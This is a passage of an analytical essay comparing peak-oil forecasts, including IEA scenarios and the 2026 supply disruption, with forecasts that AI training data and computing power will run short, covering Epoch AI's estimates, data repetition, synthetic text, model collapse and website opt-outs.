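The review's forecast is far more cautious than that of Deffeyes, who wrote in 2001 that nothing plausible could postpone the peak until 2009. It is also hard to judge, because the review's definition of oil is unclear about tight oil. The review counted crude oil and liquids from natural gas, and excluded fuels made from oil sands, oil shale, coal, gas and plants. The definition did not mention tight oil, since hardly anyone was producing it in 2009. Tight oil is crude, so the definition, read literally, includes it, and the peak had not come by 2020. If tight oil is excluded, the peak may have come before the review appeared.

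### What counts as oil

World oil statistics use at least three measures, and they give different peaks.

| Measure | What it includes | Highest output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional crude | Crude from ordinary reservoirs; some forecasters also leave out deepwater, polar and very heavy oil | Probably between 2005 and 2008 |
| Crude with condensate | All crude, including tight oil, plus condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas at the surface | Well after 2008 |
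| All liquids | The above plus propane and similar liquids from natural gas, biofuels, and fuels made from coal or gas | 2025, at about 106 million barrels a day |

A barrel of propane contains less energy than a barrel of crude, and refineries cannot turn it into diesel. Peak-oil forecasters can therefore reasonably object when official figures add all liquid fuels together. But a narrower measure also tends to give an earlier peak, because the sources it excludes are mostly newer and still growing.

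Official figures from a single organisation can be hard to compare. The 2025 outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries and is separate from the American EIA, put world demand in 2024 at 100 million barrels a day. The IEA's monthly figures imply about 105 million for 2025. Demand cannot plausibly have grown by 5 million in a year, so most of the gap must come from differences in what the two series count.

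### Did conventional oil peak?

The strongest evidence for the forecasters came from the IEA. In the main scenario of its November 2010 outlook, crude oil output never regained its 2006 peak of 70 million barrels a day, and natural gas liquids and unconventional oil supplied the growth. In 2018 the IEA said that conventional crude output had peaked in 2008 at 69.5 million barrels a day and had since fallen by about 2.5 million.

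On this measure, Deffeyes was only one to three years early, and Campbell and Laherrère were right that conventional oil would peak before 2010. Price data also support their forecasts, since the price of oil roughly tripled between 2003 and 2008 but conventional output hardly grew. This resembles the American record after 1973 and suggests that cheap conventional oil was getting harder to produce.

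The later decline is weaker evidence. Prices fell by about half after 2014, so companies spent less on new fields, and OPEC and its allies restricted their output from 2017. Tight oil also took customers who might otherwise have bought conventional oil. Conventional output fell by only about 4 percent in a decade, which is much closer to a plateau than to the steep decline people had feared.

*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) makes a similar defence for the United States by fitting one logistic curve to conventionally extracted oil and another to oil from fracturing. Modis calls the first fit excellent. According to that fit, conventional extraction reached its midpoint in June 1976, give or take three months, and 85 percent of the eventual total had been extracted by early 2018.

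This is less impressive than it sounds, because the midpoint is also the fitted peak, which comes six years too late, far outside the stated uncertainty. The curve's forecasts for 2020 and 2025 imply about 1.2 billion barrels of conventional oil in 2018, but Modis gives 1.7 billion for that year. Errors of this size are hard to see in the smooth running total, as they are in Hubbert's own fits.

The forecasts provide a better test, because the data end in the spring of 2018.

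| Year | Forecast conventional output, billion barrels | Forecast output from fracturing | Forecast total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.08 | 2.98 | 4.06 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 0.86 | 2.04 | 2.90 | 5.0 |
| 2030 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.34 | |

The forecast total for 2020 was almost exactly right, but only because the pandemic cut output by about 8 percent that year. By 2025 the country was producing about 70 percent more than forecast. Splitting the data helped the logistic curve describe the first rise and fall well, but did not improve its prediction of the second.

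### When a narrower definition is fair

A forecaster can fairly exclude some kinds of oil if he says so in advance and gives a reason. Hubbert did this in 1956 when he listed oil shale and tar sands separately from crude. Sorrell and colleagues also did this, and warned that a peak in conventional oil would mean a peak in liquid fuels only if other sources could not replace the lost production in time.

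A forecast's conclusion also has to match its definition of a peak. Campbell warned that peak oil could lead to war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Those consequences would require a general fuel shortage, so a peak in one category does not support the warning if other categories more than make up for it. Such a peak would support a more modest claim, for example that new oil would be expensive, which turned out to be largely true.

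Tight oil is a difficult case because companies have to extract it differently from ordinary crude. But most forecasters did not mention it before 2008, so excluding it afterwards credits them with a distinction they had not made. Modis compares fracturing to a mutation that creates a new species with its own growth curve. That may be a good description, but if forecasters can add a new curve whenever output rises unexpectedly, no such rise can count against their original forecast.

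### Errors in the official price forecasts

Official forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In 2000 the IEA assumed that oil would cost about $21 a barrel until 2010, and the EIA's forecast was similar. The price in 2010 averaged about $80, or roughly $63 in 2000 dollars. The IEA also expected the world to use around 115 million barrels a day in 2020, but use was only about 100 million in 2019, before the pandemic.

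Lower consumption at a much higher price suggests that supply was tighter than the IEA had assumed, as the peak-oil forecasters had argued. Weak demand could explain the low consumption, but it would also have kept prices down. Demand from China grew faster than expected in the middle of the decade, which explains part of the price rise but not why total consumption ended up so far below the forecast.

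Critics of peak oil were no better at predicting prices. In July 2003, Oil & Gas Journal observed that most oil companies were not preparing for much higher prices, and took this as a sign that they had rejected a near-term peak. The companies were right that total output would keep growing, but anyone who bought expensive oil reserves that month would have made a large profit by 2008.

Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who believed Saudi output was close to its limit, greatly overestimated how much oil prices would rise. In August 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, he bet the *New York Times* columnist John Tierney $5,000 that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $71 in those dollars. Simmons died in August 2010, and his estate paid the bet.

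The bet was a poor test of peak oil because it required the price to triple in five years. Oil passed $140 in July 2008, before a deep recession cut demand. Neither side's theory was much help in predicting the price. Simmons's figure was 2.8 times too high, and the official forecasts from around 2000 were about three times too low.

### Supply peaks and demand peaks

Production can also peak because people stop wanting the product, as in Deming's example of Pennsylvania anthracite. Output reached about 100 million tons in 1917 and then fell for most of the century, although several billion tons are still in the ground. Long strikes in the 1920s made supplies unreliable, and households found oil and gas cleaner and easier to heat with.

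The two causes can overlap. Miners had worked the easiest seams first, and the cost of deeper mines gave customers another reason to stop buying anthracite. But a shortage would have made the remaining coal more valuable, giving companies good reason to mine those billions of tons.

Prices help to distinguish a peak caused by falling demand from one caused by short supply. Output and prices tend to fall together when demand falls, but when supply runs short, prices rise as output falls, as they did for American oil after 1973. Rising prices cannot show whether depletion, a cartel or a war caused the shortage.

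### The IEA's scenarios

Most recent discussion of a world oil peak concerns demand. The IEA publishes several scenarios, each based on certain policies, and in all of its 2024 scenarios oil demand levelled off or fell within the decade, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2025 the agency brought back a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in force. Carbon Brief's *IEA* links the scenario's return to pressure from the Trump administration, while the agency said it was worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had passed.

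| Scenario | Edition | Peak in demand, million barrels a day | Demand in 2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | November 2025 | None before 2050 | 105 | 113 in 2050 |
| Stated Policies | November 2025 | 102, around 2030 | 100 | Falls further |
| Stated Policies | November 2026 | About 103, around 2030 | Just over 101 | Slow decline |
| Additional Response | November 2026 | Before 2035 | 97 | 85 in 2050 |

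The Current Policies figures come from S&P Global (2025), and the first set of Stated Policies figures from Argus Media. Stated Policies includes measures that governments have firmly planned but not yet put into force. The 2026 peak of about 103 million barrels is less certain because it comes from an opinion piece hostile to the agency, by Blackmon (2026) in *X Post*. The other 2026 figures appear in Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026).

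The Additional Response Case, new in 2026, assumes that governments react to the war in the Persian Gulf by moving faster towards electricity and efficiency. In this case, electric vehicles alone replace more than 11 million barrels of daily oil demand. But the main scenarios changed little from the year before, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. Oil Review's *МЕА* (2026) reports that the agency stresses none of the scenarios is a forecast.

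Demand peaks in Stated Policies because of policy and because buyers choose other technologies. Without the additional policies, demand keeps growing to 2050, although S&P Global reports that the price then exceeds $100 a barrel. Existing fields decline in that scenario, and the industry needs new projects equivalent to 25 million barrels a day within a decade. Depletion therefore raises costs and the need for investment, but it does not set a fixed date when output must fall.

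If demand peaks around 2030, the date will match the UK review's forecast quite well. But the match should not count as a success for the theory of depletion if demand peaked because drivers bought electric cars.

### The fall in supply in 2026

World oil supply fell by an average of 4.8 million barrels a day in 2026, according to the IEA estimate in WAM (2026). The drop was about 4.5 percent of the previous year's supply, and prices rose steeply. On a graph, it looks like the supply peak that forecasters had predicted for decades.

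The cause was war. Before the conflict, about 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and Gulf producers could not export most of that oil by other routes. Attacks on energy infrastructure also reduced Russian supply. Libnanews' *Oil* (2026) reports that the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana were expected to add a combined 1.6 million barrels a day, which would replace only part of the loss.

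The speed of the fall is also evidence against depletion as its cause. At the growth rate Hubbert fitted to American oil, a logistic curve drops by only about 0.1 percent in the first year after its peak. Production in the regions Brandt studied declined by a median of 2.6 percent a year. Output could fall by 4.5 percent without a war if companies stopped investing everywhere at once, since existing fields lose at least 4 percent a year, but companies did not do that in 2026.

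The recovery is even better evidence, because depleted fields do not refill when shipping resumes. Supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, and Gulf crude exports returned to 82 percent of their pre-war level, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026). The Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply by November, which is less than a month of world supply. Most of that oil is presumably still underground.

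The IEA expects supply to rise by 6.6 million barrels a day in 2027 to a record 108.1 million, with the Gulf providing 5.3 million of the increase. Attacks on shipping could still prevent this. It expects demand to rise by only 2 million barrels a day to about 104.3 million, still slightly below its 2025 level. Petrochemical plants account for almost 80 percent of the increase in demand, because high prices have led drivers to use less fuel and buy more electric cars. The agency therefore expects a growing surplus of oil a year after the largest supply disruption on record.

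## Training data as a stock that could run out

Some AI researchers expect human writing to run short much as Hubbert expected oil to. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about three-quarters of an English word on average. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and that by 2024 Meta was training even its smallest Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion, fifty times as many.

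Hubbert's quantities have rough counterparts for text:

| Oil | Text |
|---|---|
| Oil in place | Everything people have written and stored |
| Ultimate recovery | All the text that developers can obtain and that helps a model learn |
| Cumulative production | The distinct text in the largest training set so far |
| Yearly production | The amount by which the largest training set grows in a year |

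Training data differs from oil in one important way, which is that using it does not use it up. Rival companies can train on the same text, and each can use it again for its next model. They can run out only of text that a model has not yet seen and could still learn something from.

Hubbert's premise of a single rise and fall applies only to the yearly additions to the training set. Once developers have used all the existing text worth having, the additions shrink to whatever people write each year, but the training set itself does not shrink. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. A plateau in the size of training sets would still matter, because much of the improvement in language models has come from making them larger.

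The assumption of continued growth has held for text so far, though it depends on developers being able to afford the computing power. The assumption of a fixed total is more doubtful.

### Two estimates of the stock

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much high-quality text existed, meaning text from sources that filter what they publish, such as books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that many readers had recommended. They worked as follows:

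1. Count the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. For papers, up to 170 million at 6,000 words each gives about a trillion words.
2. Look at the training sets that developers were using, in which these three sources made up 30 to 50 percent of the text.
3. Scale up the count accordingly, which gives about 9 trillion words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens.

The largest training set had 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling in size about every 16 months. On that trend, developers would use up the high-quality text in 2024, and almost surely before 2027. All text, regardless of quality, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

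The estimate relied on the data mixtures that developers preferred in 2022. If they had used more web pages and fewer books, the same calculation would have given a larger stock. The estimate was an appraisal in Zimmermann's sense, and it changed as soon as developers found a new use for material they had been throwing away.

The revised estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) starts from the size of the web. Google reports how many pages contain a given word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, its index must hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. These pages contain roughly 500 trillion tokens. After excluding text too poor to use and allowing for developers to train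 on the rest several times, they estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They projected use in two ways and combined the results. One simply extends the past growth of training sets. The other starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, training takes about 6*ND* operations. A model makes the best use of a given amount of compute when it has about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N* = *D*/20 and

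*C* = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3*D*²

The amount of training text therefore needs to grow only with the square root of compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which by this formula would use about 400 trillion tokens.

| | 2022 version | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | Books, papers, code, news and selected web pages | Carefully filtered web pages, with repetition |
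| Stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Growth of training sets | About 1.7 times a year | About 2.4 times a year |
| Central date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Likely range | 2023 to 2027 | 2026 to 2032 |

Two findings raised the estimate of the stock. The first, that filtered web text could train models better than curated collections of books and papers, raised it about fivefold. The second, that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these take 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The published figure is 300 trillion, so the factors are presumably rounded.

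Epoch AI raised its estimate for text thirtyfold in less than two years, and hardly any of the increase was new writing. The Geological Survey took thirteen years to raise its estimate for the Bakken 24-fold. Both estimates rose mainly because people had learned how to use what was already there. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* quotes Sevilla as "a bit more optimistic" because broader kinds of data might be enough to keep models growing even if they are less useful than the best text.

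By then, Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, about one and a half times the 2022 version's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text. An earlier online essay, which the 2022 paper set out to improve on, was further off. It concluded that the available text could support a model only 1.6 times the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. Two years later Meta released a model nearly six times Chinchilla's size, trained on eleven times as much text.

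Villalobos and colleagues estimated when developers would have used all the public human text if training sets kept growing. They did not predict that AI would stop improving then. In 2022 they said that synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written or rewritten, could make the stock almost unlimited, and in 2024 they concluded that developers would probably get past the shortage.

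### How little time a larger stock buys

A thirtyfold increase in the stock moved the central date by only four years because training sets grow so quickly. They become about 2.4 times larger each year (0.38 orders of magnitude), so a tenfold larger stock would last only 1/0.38 = 2.6 years longer. At Hubbert's growth rate for American oil, a tenfold larger total would have added more than thirty years.

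Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the time to full use is log₁₀(stock/15 trillion)/0.38:

| Stock, trillion tokens | Years from April 2024 | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| 300 | 3.4 | Late 2027 |
| 400 | 3.8 | Early 2028 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| 3,000 | 6.1 | Mid-2030 |

The bottom row shows roughly how much text developers would have if they added private messages and closed social networks to the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that these two additions each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using both would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would ever use them on that scale, because people wrote the messages without expecting a company to train on them, competing platforms control the text, and much of it is low quality.

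Shen and colleagues are more hopeful about private data and propose training models across people's phones. They estimate that smartphones generated 33 billion gigabytes in five years. But they assumed a gigabyte per device, and most of what phones store is presumably pictures and video, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much text there is.

Printed books are another source of data that developers could pay for. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic, an AI company, could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If a tenth of all books were already digital, which was the 2022 paper's rough guess, scanning the rest would add at most about 20 trillion tokens. Even if a model trained on each book four times, this would delay the date when data runs out by only about three months. Books might be more useful per token than web pages, but they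 would have to be far more useful to change the date much.

The forecasters therefore have a good answer to the objection that they undercounted the stock, but only while training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, a tenfold larger stock would last 5.7 years longer, and at 1.2 times it would last more than twelve years longer. The 2024 revision used a much higher growth rate than the 2022 version. At the earlier rate, the 300 trillion tokens would have lasted until about 2030.

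Developers can also use text faster than the compute formula suggests. A small model trained on extra text costs less to run than a large one of similar ability, so companies with many customers often choose more text and fewer parameters. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model used about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the standard ratio. Epoch AI projects that training at five times the standard ratio would bring the date of full use forward to 2027, and training at 100 times the ratio would bring it forward to 2025.

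Full use would slow improvement rather than stop it at once. Researchers measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and a common formula for it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

No model can remove *E*, because text is never fully predictable. With *D* fixed, developers can still shrink the middle term by adding parameters, until the last term sets a floor. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would yield gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. The formula also shows that text has diminishing returns. DeepMind's researchers put β at about 0.28, so ten times as much text cuts the last term by slightly less than half. Unlike barrels of oil, which all burn equally well, the last trillion tokens are worth much less than the first.

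### Sutskever's "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the idea its slogan on 13 December 2024, when he said the field had reached "peak data" and called data the fossil fuel of AI. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) reports that he was speaking in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where he accepted a prize for a 2014 paper. He said pre-training in its present form would end. Computing power was growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, he argued, but data was not, because "we have but one internet".

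He also said the existing data would still take the field quite far. He mentioned three possible next steps: models that act on their own, synthetic data, and more computation when a model answers a question.

The Decoder, reporting on the talk, noted that people can copy data files but not oil, and suggested that Sutskever was probably thinking of the knowledge in the data, which copying does not increase. That reading seems right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because Sutskever gave no total or growth rate and nobody publishes a yearly count of unseen knowledge. The claim was premature if taken to be about the size of training sets. Four months after the talk, the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous generation. However, some of those tokens were synthetic, so Alibaba had not necessarily found twice as much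 human writing.

Sutskever still held this view in November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, he called the data "very clearly finite" and said that pre-training would run out of it "at some point", which is a milder claim than saying the peak had already come. He also mentioned reports that Google had found a way to get more out of pre-training. By then Sutskever was running his own company, which was betting more on new research ideas than on scale, so he had a commercial interest in this view as well as long experience.

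### Reading the same text again

If the stock is the text a model can still learn from, its size depends on how much a model learns from one reading. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured this in more than 400 training runs for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Their models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest runs processed 900 billion tokens. They gave models the same amount of computation but different amounts of distinct text, so models with less text went through it more times. Each complete pass is called an epoch.

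One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 178 billion distinct tokens once, and another of the same size read 44 billion four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. To describe the results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the loss formula with an effective number:

*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − exp(−*R*/*R*\*))

Here *U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* the number of repetitions after the first reading, and *R*\* a constant they estimated at about 15. While *R* is small, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. As *R* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and *D*′ approaches 16*U*.

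| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Extra years at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 1.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 2.7 |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 3.1 |
| No limit | 16 times | 3.2 |

Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so most of the extra years in the table are already in its forecast. The formula also overestimates the value of repeating text many times. Models that went through their text 44 times got worse partway through training because of overfitting, which means they were memorising the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text.

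Kim and colleagues started from that failure. They asked how low the loss could go if a developer had unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, both more epochs and more parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

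*L* = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43

with *N* in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43. They got below this by training several models of 300 million parameters separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Three such models together already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With unlimited numbers of them and better settings, the limit fell to 3.27. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single model tends to settle for one of several useful clues in the text, while models that start from different random settings pick up different ones.

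The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the limit reached by combining large models with averaging. That method already repeated its text the best number of times, so the gain would add to what repetition provides. At the current rate, the gain would equal about 1.9 years of growth in training sets.

That figure is uncertain because it compares limits that nobody has reached. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve for single models to four model sizes. Their training text was also 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's, and only extrapolation suggests that the gain persists at larger scales. But some of their results don't depend on these limits. They trained one small model to imitate eight averaged models, and it kept 83 percent of the improvement at an eighth of the size. In a test on mathematical text, averaged models trained with repeated passes over 4 billion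 tokens outperformed the standard method with 73 billion.

A different kind of model may benefit even more from repeated text. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. A text diffusion model fills in tokens hidden at random, so it has different tokens to predict each time it sees the same page. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to both kinds. The value of *R*\* for diffusion models was in the hundreds, many times higher than for ordinary models. Diffusion models need much more computation to reach the same loss, which is why few developers had chosen them when text was plentiful. The limit of 16 readings' worth therefore applies to one training method, and forecasters who treat it as a property of the text repeat Hubbert's mistake of assuming that the rock fixed the recovery rate at its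 1956 level.

### Text that models write

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model paraphrase web pages in other styles, such as encyclopedia entries or questions and answers, and trained new models on the originals and paraphrases together. This sped up pre-training about threefold. The paraphrases contain only the facts in the originals, but present them more clearly and in forms closer to how people later question the model.

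In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on repeated text with training on paraphrases. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 23.8 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for a model trained once on each of ten different paraphrases. Since the facts and the number of passes were the same, the varied wording must have made the difference. But the gain is modest, and it concerns how well a model learns known facts.

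In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the mixture on a larger scale by training more than a thousand models. Paraphrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third paraphrases and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training set was large. So paraphrases can make a stock of human text last considerably longer, but in these experiments they did not replace it.

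The main worry about synthetic text is model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Nature*. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process for several generations. The text grew steadily worse, and a passage about medieval church towers eventually turned into a list of jackrabbits.

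When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions some fact, and that each generation of models trains on 10,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of those documents mentions the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent, and if none does, no later generation can recover it.

The experiment threw away the human text after the first generation, which a real developer has no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all of it and added each generation's output to the pile. They worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations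 is proportional to *n*. If the data accumulates, the error is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times its starting value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

This reply is convincing about collapse, since archives already hold the web as it was before language models became common. It is less convincing about supply. If the error stays below a ceiling, synthetic text does little harm, but it may still help less than new human text would. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), found that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and slightly wrong, adding more data of the same mixture eventually stops helping, even when the share is small. Shen and colleagues add that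 synthetic text tends to reproduce common ways of writing and neglect rare ones, and that outside mathematics and code nobody has an objective way to check its quality.

The web also contains a growing amount of unlabelled text written by models. Developers can keep the old human text, but they cannot easily tell how much of the yearly 3 percent growth still comes from people.

### Learning from graded attempts

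In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The grades add information that no person needs to have written down.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a pre-trained model on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. In 2024, Google DeepMind had trained its geometry program, AlphaGeometry, on 100 million theorems and proofs that the program generated itself, with no human solutions. It solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In fields with checkable answers, computing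 power limits the supply of training material far more than the amount of human writing does.

But in reinforcement learning, a model learns little from each attempt. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and learns nothing until then. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only if both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.011 bits per attempt, even if each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. Pre-training, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. This comparison understates the value of reinforcement learning a little, since a bit about whether a proof works is probably more useful than a bit about which synonym an author chose. Still, the small amount learned per attempt explains why developers were, by Sutskever's second-hand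 account, already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained ones solved more problems when given many attempts at each. This suggests that training had made the models more reliable at things they could already do. Researchers at Nvidia soon found that, with much longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of tries. The limit that Yue and colleagues found was therefore at least partly due to short training.

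It is less clear how far such skills spread to tasks that nobody can grade automatically. To explain why models did better on tests than in everyday work, Sutskever compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it, but has a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100. This is only an analogy, but if he is right, developers have to build a separate set of graded tasks for each skill they want, which takes skilled labour. Building these tasks is slower than collecting web pages, but companies can get more of them by paying more.

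### Websites that close

Unlike oil in the ground, the stock of usable text shrinks when website owners withdraw their consent. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should leave alone. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, checked 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. In about a year, owners had used these files to close off 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which are legal text that a crawler does not read, restricted 45 percent of C4.

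Websites can now restrict AI crawlers more easily. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking these crawlers by default on new sites that join its network.

Because data use grows so quickly, losing 45 percent of the stock would bring full use forward by only about eight months, and losing 5 percent by about three weeks. The same growth weakens both the case that closures will stop AI and the case that large discoveries will save it.

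The losses may still matter for particular subjects. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, presumably because other sites contain the same information. But leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

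Restrictions on web crawling also affect new text more than old. Obeying a robots.txt file is voluntary, and the file does not delete copies that developers made earlier. A company that collected web text in 2020 therefore has material that a newcomer cannot easily get.

### What developers do not publish

Epoch AI's window for full use opened in 2026, but outsiders cannot check whether the leading developers have reached that point. OpenAI declined to describe its training data when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their training sets. Nobody outside these companies knows how much distinct human text they use, how many times they train on it, how much synthetic text they add, or what private text they have bought.

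Developers who release their models for others to download are usually more open, though their figures point in different directions:

| Model | Released | Training tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5 |

Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens match Epoch AI's trend exactly, since 15 trillion tokens growing 2.4 times in a year makes 36 trillion. But Alibaba reached that total partly by using synthetic text and text that a model had extracted from scanned documents. Kimi K2 was trained on hardly more text than Llama 3 had been fifteen months earlier, although Kimi K2 had more than twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, said it tried to make the model learn more from each token because high-quality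 human text was scarce.

Kimi K2 is not clear evidence that training sets have stopped growing because text is scarce, since Moonshot AI used only about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimated stock. The company lacked text of the quality it wanted at a price it could pay. The slowdown might also have come from a limited supply of chips, or from the discovery that better filtering works as well as more text. Fitting a logistic curve to these four figures could not separate these causes, just as it could not separate depletion from the Depression in Hubbert's oil data.

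## Computing power as a limit on growth

A chip that trains one model this month can train another next month, and factories make more chips every year. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the product of four quantities:

*C* = *n* × *f* × *u* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *f* the operations per second each chip can perform at full speed, *u* the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and *t* the length of the training run in seconds. Training a model uses up none of these, so computing power has no counterpart to ultimate recovery. The formula also does not imply that training runs must shrink after a peak.

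People who expect computing power to cap AI are making a claim about growth. Training runs have grown far faster than the economy, the chip industry or the electricity supply, and they cannot keep doing so once they take up most of what those can provide. Suppose a developer uses an amount *x* of some input and could obtain at most *L*. If its use grows by a factor of *G* each year and the limit by a factor of *H*, the time left is

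*T* = ln(*L*/*x*) / ln(*G*/*H*)

For a fixed stock, *H* is 1, and the formula shows that even a much higher limit adds little time, the result that favoured Hubbert. But if supply grows nearly as fast as use, the time left can be very long, so a forecaster has to predict both growth rates. When the time runs out, use grows more slowly rather than declining.

### Forecasts from 2020 and 2022

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used 1,058 research papers to measure how computation increased with accuracy on standard tests. On ImageNet, where a model must name what a photograph shows, computation rose with roughly the ninth power of performance (the inverse of the error rate). Halving the error therefore took about 500 (2⁹) times as much computation, with a statistical uncertainty range of 130 to 15,000 times. In theory, halving the error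 might have taken only 16 times as much.

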